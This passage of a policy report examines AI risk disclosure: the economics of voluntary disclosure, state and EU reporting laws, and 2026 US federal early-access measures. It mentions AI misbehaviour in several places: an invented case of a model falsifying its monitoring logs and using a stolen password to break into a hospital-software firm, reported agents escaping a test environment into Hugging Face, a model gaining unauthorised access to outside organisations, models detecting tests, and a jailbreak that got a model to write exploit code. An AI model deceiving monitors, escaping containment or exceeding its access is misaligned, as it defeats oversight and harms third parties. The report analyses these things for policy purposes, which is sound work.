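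The ten firms in the example also all knew their own scores, but an AI developer may not have run the relevant test. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, the economist Dye showed in 1985 that this is enough to keep some firms from disclosing, because outsiders can't tell a firm with bad results from one with no results. If the example also included ten untested firms whose scores would average 55, and disclosure were free again, the unraveling would stop with the tested firms at 10, 20, 30 and 40 still silent. Outsiders would estimate each one's score at about 46. A firm that expects a bad result may prefer not to test, a practice that Ezell and Bucknall found in older industries.

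A real developer has hundreds of results rather than one score, and can publish only the flattering ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how buyers choose among AI systems, notes that sellers can also delay bad news, bury it or make their products harder to compare. It gives the example of food labels, which makers of healthy products used voluntarily but makers of unhealthy ones often did not. Mandatory labels made the bad attributes visible and changed what people bought.

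Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did when it admitted that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' chats. The simple argument does not easily explain this, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows mathematically that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead firms to reveal unfavourable news systematically. A company may also publish bad news because it expects the news to come out anyway.

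These failures strengthen the case for requiring disclosure, but more detail is not always better. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a profit-maximising certifier designs tests that leave some sellers uninformed about their own quality. A regulator that wants to inform the market prefers a less precise test, because more sellers take it and buyers can then infer more from a seller's silence. The analysis concerns ordinary goods, but it suggests that the public could learn more from a rough safety grade for every frontier AI model than from a detailed one that weaker developers avoid.

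There is also evidence from outside AI that mandatory disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report their emissions. But emissions are easier to measure than AI risk, and the companies had a clear way to reduce them.

### What subscribers can buy

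Noticing what a company has left out takes time and expertise, and some organisations pay others to do it. They buy subscription news, newsletters about regulation, analysts' databases and academic journals. These mostly provide earlier news, better sources and help understanding public documents, but no subscription includes a developer's test transcripts.

In a public records dispute in the autumn of 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give a nonprofit group, the Protect Democracy Project, key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI. The Information, a subscription outlet, reported on the refusal letter in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Anyone could read that the request had been refused, but the free text ended before the government's reasons, which a campaigner would have needed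 to challenge the refusal. The nonprofit had the letter and was free to publish it, so the paywall did not make the information secret.

Regulatory news services work similarly. The free text of MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* reported that Anthropic had, in a rare move, let the British institute test a model before launch. It ended with the words "The results", followed by an invitation to register. The story was probably about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic had already mentioned that test in its own free announcement. A subscriber would have saved some searching and perhaps gained some context.

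Databases can offer information that developers do not publish themselves. An analyst's reconstruction may be wrong, but it is often better than nothing. The Information sells organisation charts and a database of AI data centres. Only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed how they organised the teams behind their flagship models, and the companies with the largest models disclosed the least about their computing power.

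Journal paywalls are probably a smaller obstacle in AI than in medicine, because AI researchers usually post their papers online for free. Paywalls matter more in the other fields that a risk assessment draws on, such as virology, law and economics. Research4Life, a partnership between UN agencies and publishers, gives institutions in many poorer countries free or cheap access to academic journals, but it was not designed to supply news about AI regulation.

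### Who can pay, and whether it matters

Nobody appears to have measured how paywalls affect AI policy, or how many legislators, charities and officials in poorer countries subscribe to the specialist outlets. Differences in budget make unequal access likely. A large developer or law firm can treat a regulatory news service as a minor business expense, and a US congressional office can pay for subscriptions from its official allowance. A charity with three employees would have to weigh the same subscription against part of a salary. A ministry in a small country may have no official who works on AI full time, and then even a free subscription would not help much.

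The effect may be modest, since free outlets also report news from behind paywalls. When the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the British institute to speed up its tests, The Verge Today summarised the story for free. Readers of such summaries get the main fact, usually later and with less detail. A day's delay rarely matters for a law that takes two years to pass, but it can matter a great deal when a legislator has a hearing the next morning or a charity has a week to comment on a draft rule, and industry lobbyists are more likely to have read the full story. Researchers could test this by comparing when facts first appear in paid outlets with when they appear in legislators' questions and in submissions from charities and companies.

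Free specialist publications fill part of the gap, but they still need funding. Transformer, which reported that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were missing safety documents, disclosed that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety work, and that the writer's partner worked at Google DeepMind. Donor funding lets a small charity read the same analysis as a large company, but it gives donors some influence over which subjects get covered.

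## Laws that require confidential reports to regulators, 2025 to 2027

Journalists, analysts and charities can work only with what developers publish or insiders leak, but a law can make developers hand over more. Three American states passed such laws between September 2025 and July 2026. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under all these laws, developers publish some risk information and send the rest only to an authority, which keeps most of it confidential.

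California's governor signed SB 53, the first of the state laws, on September 29, 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It was signed on July 6, 2026, and incident reporting starts on January 1, 2027, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

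New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024. Most duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

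### What the states make developers publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, sets its thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. In Illinois, this duty starts only in 2028. Because a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will prefer "may" to "will" in the text. xAI made that change to one of its promises in 2025.

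The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Giving a model to any third party to use counts as a release, so the requirement applies even if the company shares the model only with trusted partners. But the company doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable it is.

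Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives no official a right to read that full version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill would have let the state's attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such provision.

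Illinois's law also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with its publication and framework rules. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the company may insist that this happens on its premises and without taking notes. The state sees less than the auditor, because the company sends it only a redacted copy of the audit report. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments, including rules for protecting proprietary information, answered concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, among others. In California, a State Assembly committee added an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, but the enacted law does not include it.

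### What only the states receive

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. This is the only document required under the three laws that deals specifically with models the public may never see. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and informs the state, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. None of the laws specifies what a summary must contain.

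All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. These are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with model weights that kills or injures someone. The only incident they must report without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a criminal group stole the complete weights of a frontier model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. A worrying test result, such as the one in the water company example, is not an incident either.

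SB 53 exempts both kinds of document, and employees' reports, from California's public-records law. The exemption covers whole reports, not just their sensitive passages. It allows the state to refuse a request, but the text does not forbid officials from warning the public about an incident.

California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list of documents they may share does not include the summaries on internal deployment, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A California legislator therefore has no clear way to obtain those summaries. Illinois follows the same pattern. In New York, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the regulator send both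 incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and the copies stay exempt from disclosure.

Legislators in all three states get an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents. California's reports begin on January 1, 2027. None of the three reporting sections expressly requires the state to put this report online, but none exempts it from public-records requests.

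California could also stop receiving incident reports. If its emergency office decides that a federal reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as the state's, developers may follow the federal rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to notify California. New York has the same option, but developers there would have to send the state a copy of each federal report.

### How the European rules divide the information

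The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code, a developer writes a model report before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company found, how it tested for them, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. It also covers some in-house use; *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes a clause requiring a description of the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The developer gives the report to the AI Office, the part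 of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer may redact this version only where national security law requires, so the AI Office should see trade secrets that the three states might not. The report is due by the day of release, although a company acting in good faith can file an interim version and take another 15 business days to finish.

The company has to publish a summary of the results and safeguards, without sensitive commercial or security details, only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Anyone can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The rule on emissions that opened the glyphosate studies to the public is unlikely to cover a model report.

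Beyond the reports it receives, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and that access may include source code. It can then order changes, restrict sales or withdraw the model from the market. The British institute had to negotiate for this kind of access, whereas a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

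| | Developer publishes | Only the authority receives | Who may see the confidential part next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, report on each released model | Incident reports, summaries on internal deployment | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies (incident reports only) |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California | Other government bodies (both kinds) |
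| Illinois | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | Full framework and model report, incident reports, other documents on demand | National authorities, and foreign regulators bound by confidentiality agreements |

### One incident under four laws

In this invented example, a large developer sells a model in the United States and Europe and also uses it for its own programming. At 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, an engineer discovers that the in-house copy has been sending false entries to the software that monitors it. While its real activity was hidden, the model used a stolen password to enter the network of a firm that makes scheduling software for hospitals. Nobody is hurt, and the firm's systems keep running. The developer decides the same morning that the deception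 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | March 16, 2027 (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised, combined information in the annual report due in January 2028 |
| New York | 9 a.m. on March 4 (72 hours) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, in the first annual report, due from January 1, 2028 |
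| Illinois | 9 a.m. on March 4 (72 hours) | Emergency agency and attorney general | The same, in the first annual report, due by January 1, 2029 |
| EU, under the Code | March 6 (5 days) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No scheduled incident report; perhaps a mention in an updated summary of the model report |

The state reports can be very short. The reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Under the Code, a company reports the chain of events and its response, then provides regular updates and a root cause analysis. It has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as this one, and 15 days for some other harms.

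If the developer had hesitated to call this a critical safety incident, the effect on its deadline would have depended on the state. New York's 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so putting off the decision doesn't extend the deadline. Illinois has a similar rule. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", which leaves more room to argue that it was still investigating.

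All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the intrusion had threatened hospital equipment, the company would have had until the next morning to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than the office that handles AI reports.

The states' reporting rules don't require the developer to tell the software firm, the hospitals or other AI companies whose models might behave the same way. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might require it to warn the firm. The public would wait about ten months for the California report and up to 22 months for the Illinois one. If this were the only incident that year, officials might have to leave out nearly everything to keep the company anonymous.

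### Sending different facts to different readers

The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and nine co-authors, proposed a system with more readers. It sorts information into three groups and gives each group its own recipients:

- Governments alone would learn how a company develops and uses its models, including the training data, computing power and upcoming training runs.
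- Information on risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses, would go to governments, other developers and independent experts.
- Descriptions of safeguards and of the company's risk management would go to the same three audiences.

For the March 2027 incident, the other developers and the experts would learn that the model had falsified its monitoring records and how the company caught it, but not how the company had trained the model. They might not learn which company it was either, since the paper suggests removing names from potentially damaging reports to these readers while letting governments see the names. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. The experts would receive it so that they could advise governments and developers.

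None of the three states has created this second channel. Their laws provide for sharing reports within government, but not with outside experts or other developers. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings, but without the officials and independent experts included in Kolt's plan.

The plan protects trade secrets better than it protects dangerous knowledge. In the paper's biology example, only governments see the list of biological training data, but other developers and experts also see evidence that a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen. Kolt and his co-authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, require strong security from the experts and allow developers to restrict dangerous findings to certain parts of government. But a biological test result should probably go to fewer people than a description of staff screening, and the plan would send both to the same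 three audiences. They also concede that their categories overlap, and that readers may work out a company's identity from the tests it describes.

### What to report about internal deployment

The state laws do not specify what a summary on internal deployment must contain, so a company could send two reassuring paragraphs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three co-authors, lists questions that a summary could answer. The questions cover models that do sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if the company also sells them.

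- On capabilities, the company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones, how well they do on tests of AI research skill, and what share of its in-house computing for running models they use.
- On usage, it would describe the models' tasks and how long they work without human direction.
- On safeguards, it would report how it monitors the models and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors.
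- On governance, it would state which uses it bans, who has access and how it reviews its rules.

The paper puts four disclosures first because they would be useful and place little burden on companies: the worrying behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. A fall in that share would be an early sign that AI was building its successors with less supervision. In the invented incident, the company's answers about monitoring would show whether anyone had tested for false log entries before March.

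Charnock and his co-authors want an update after every significant change, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Some facts could do harm if published immediately. For example, news of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research might push competitors to speed up their own. A regulator could receive the exact figures in confidence while the public saw a rougher version.

The paper would, for now, let companies decide which details to publish and which to send only to regulators. It acknowledges that outsiders would find the answers hard to check, but argues that companies have little incentive to mislead because their statements form a written record that could later be used against them. That reasoning works for published statements, but a confidential summary deters dishonesty only if someone who knows the facts can eventually check it. California's whistleblower protection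 helps because a safety team member who believes a summary is false can tell the attorney general without breaking a company contract.

### Whether secrecy makes the reports better

California's legislature justified the secrecy on safety grounds, finding that the reports might contain information that could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. This is persuasive for reports that describe an unfixed weakness and for details of internal monitoring, which could help a thief or, as Charnock et al. point out, a misaligned model trying to evade its monitors. Both reasons for secrecy eventually expire. Once the developer has fixed the weakness in the March example, the date and type of the incident would help an attacker very little.

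Confidentiality might also make companies more candid, as it does pilots, but pilots also get limited immunity, which the state laws don't offer. In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can seek the law's civil penalties. Exempting reports from public-records requests also does not, by itself, keep a company's own records out of a lawsuit. Lawyers are therefore likely to edit reports carefully even if the public will never see them.

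*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from their reports and penalizing false ones. This would address the lawyers' concern more directly than secrecy does. The protection should not cover liability for the incident itself, or a company could escape the consequences of an accident simply by reporting it.

Secrecy makes regulatory capture, in which a regulator becomes too close to the companies it oversees, harder to notice. Only a few developers are large enough to fall under these laws, so the same officials and company lawyers will deal with each other repeatedly. An official can accept a vague summary every quarter without embarrassment because nobody outside can read it. Confidentiality also protected the examiners who were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank. However, a developer cannot lawfully stop reporting to a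 regulator whose criticism it dislikes.

States could keep the dangerous details secret and still allow an outside check. Within a month of receiving a report, an agency could publish a summary giving the report's date, the type of incident and whether officials had asked further questions. Officials could delay the summary while a weakness remained unfixed. Legislators or a state auditor could read a sample of the full reports in private and say publicly whether the agency was handling them properly. New York could try publishing these summaries without a new law, since the RAISE Act lets its regulator consider additional publication requirements.

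### Whether regulators can judge what they receive

A confidential report is of little use to an agency that cannot judge its quality. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists four things a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is better equipped to protect confidential reports than to act on them. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which already deals with cyberattacks, hosts the state's reporting portal. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries on internal deployment, and the New York and Illinois laws don't require a review of such summaries either. SB 53 also gives the office no power of its own to test a model, inspect a company or order a change. An official who finds a summary unconvincing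 can ask for more information, but the company can decline. The attorney general can sue if someone notices that a document is false or missing.

New York's regulator is better equipped. The Department of Financial Services has long experience with confidential records because it supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for its new AI office in shares set by the department, and the office can write additional reporting rules. Illinois also charges developers fees to cover its costs. Compulsory fees do not give companies the influence that voluntary funding would. But they cannot guarantee that a state will find people who understand frontier models, because it has to compete with the labs to hire them.

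Some critics doubt that better staffing would be enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for overseeing AI, from tools that help judges decide sentences to voluntary promises by frontier developers. Requiring a company to disclose how its sentencing software works would solve much of the problem, because a statistician could check it. But recent frontier models can detect tests and change their behaviour, so even complete records may not show an expert how a model will act outside them. Rost concluded that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable relative to their overseers.

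Rost rated all six cases alone and warned that the sample could not separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. A regulator can also do useful work without fully understanding a model, such as checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the March incident contradicted February's summary, and whether people still review changes to the training process. Rost's argument is a reason to doubt any report that relies mainly on a model's good behaviour in tests, and to prefer the European approach, in which officials can examine the model as well as the paperwork.

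### The first evidence from enforcement

There is little evidence yet on how well the state laws work. California's is the only one in force before 2027. The state's portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, but its page does not give the number received, and the first annual report is not due until January 2027.

An incident in July 2026 shows how uncertain the duty to report can be. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 was already in force, but the break-in alone would not have required a report because it caused no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. The duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, whether that deception raised catastrophic risk enough, and whether the evaluation was designed to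 provoke it. A test of hacking skill probably was not designed to provoke deception, but a company's lawyers could dispute all three points.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission's AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. An agency that could only receive summaries would have had to stop at those documents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the AI Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

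The process has been slow compared with the industry's pace. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the cases would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models and could open that month, although the decision might slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that officials were still studying the companies' answers. By then, almost five months had passed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had released two new versions of its leading model since the start of September.

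*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the companies' evaluations. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a planned trial, not an escape from a closed one. The Commission has a stronger case if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, because the developer's duties to manage its risks would then apply. If the companies win this argument, the Commission could lack power over accidents that happen before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

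## The US government takes first access, April to November 2026

The US federal government set up a way to see new models before anyone else outside the developer, while the states and the European Union were writing their reporting rules in public. The process began with alarm over a single model and took about four months. Most of the rules for this federal access remain unpublished.

### The restricted release of Mythos

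When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it offered the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally good model.

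Anthropic had already used Mythos to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic described only flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April.

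That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's named partners. The other banks could take precautions but probably could not try the model on their own systems.

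Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in mid-April. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies also wanted to join the list of organisations with access, which Anthropic controlled at that point.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would join the programme. The first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in under two months.

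### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up this process:

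1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are tests of how good a model is at cyberattacks, and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive government networks, decides after consulting other officials.
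3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

The order never defines "covered frontier model", because the definition depends on the classified threshold. The state laws, by contrast, set a public threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a developer may not know in advance whether the federal order covers its model. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on a federal standard.

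The benchmarks measure only cyber ability, so a model would not be covered for being unusually good at designing biological viruses or deceiving its developer. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as keeping models aligned with human values, to AI security.

A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's 30-day maximum is a compromise, but it would be an improvement for testers because it is long enough for most of the British institute's full procedure. The order sets no minimum, and it doesn't specify how long the trusted partners' turn lasts. If a developer handed over a model on September 1 and the government used all 30 days, partners could have it on October 1,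 but the public would have no set date for access.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. But lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that declined might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

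It was also unclear who would do the testing. The order relies partly on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Sources told CNN that some officials wanted to send the tests through the NSA. Others thought only CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would hinder the testing.

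### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, citing unnamed sources. The pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect. The officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. Asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

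CAISI kept testing models, according to two unnamed sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to act on its findings. The halt meant CAISI could no longer influence releases by publishing its findings, which an agency can do even without the power to stop a release. It also interrupted reports the administration had reason to like, since the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

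### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Also on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was on sale to the public for three days, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The department could restrict access inside the country because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

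Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter to reporters.

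Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also develops its own models, raised the concern. Its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that made it identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concern to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), although he did not directly oversee AI testing.

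Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of programmers' harmless requests.

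CAISI tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary may be fair, but the public had to rely on it because CAISI was no longer publishing.

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that a licence was "no longer required". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic, seen by Reuters, which said the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these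 and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also publicly promised chosen agencies earlier access to models that advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would provide staff and computing power for testing.

The executive order ruled out a mandatory licence only under its own section on frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed one under export law. The order's offer of early access now seems less voluntary, because a developer that turns it down knows the government can use export law to shut off its model.

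### GPT-5.6 and its approved users

OpenAI had to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. In late June, Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to one unnamed source who spoke to Axios. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

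OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo obtained by The Information that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. He said publicly that the process was not quite optimal.

Less than a month after an order that offered voluntary testing, the government had influenced who could use the newest models from two leading developers, but it had not yet written the framework meant to govern such decisions.

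### GOLD EAGLE and the unpublished framework

The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched one on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. Models such as Mythos can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may scan the same software and report the same problem. A clearinghouse can confirm which flaws are real, rank them by urgency and coordinate the release of fixes. The security manager of a water company, who gets little help from system cards, could benefit from this without reading any risk assessment.

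According to Protect Democracy, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE in a short press release that named no participating companies and did not give the terms of participation or the programme's legal authority. Anthropic had already promised to join. The programme relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the protection without seeing the programme's terms.

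The framework for reviewing new models was ready by the August 1 deadline. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished but declined to describe it. According to an Axios report quoted in the complaint, the official said the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing the next day. A company outside that meeting could volunteer for the framework but might not be able to read it first.

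### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would fill in. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Information quoted an unnamed White House official describing the plan, and Reuters relayed the account in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Another unnamed official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the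 centre six months earlier, before the halt on publishing.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, reports that critics feared political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Supporters thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

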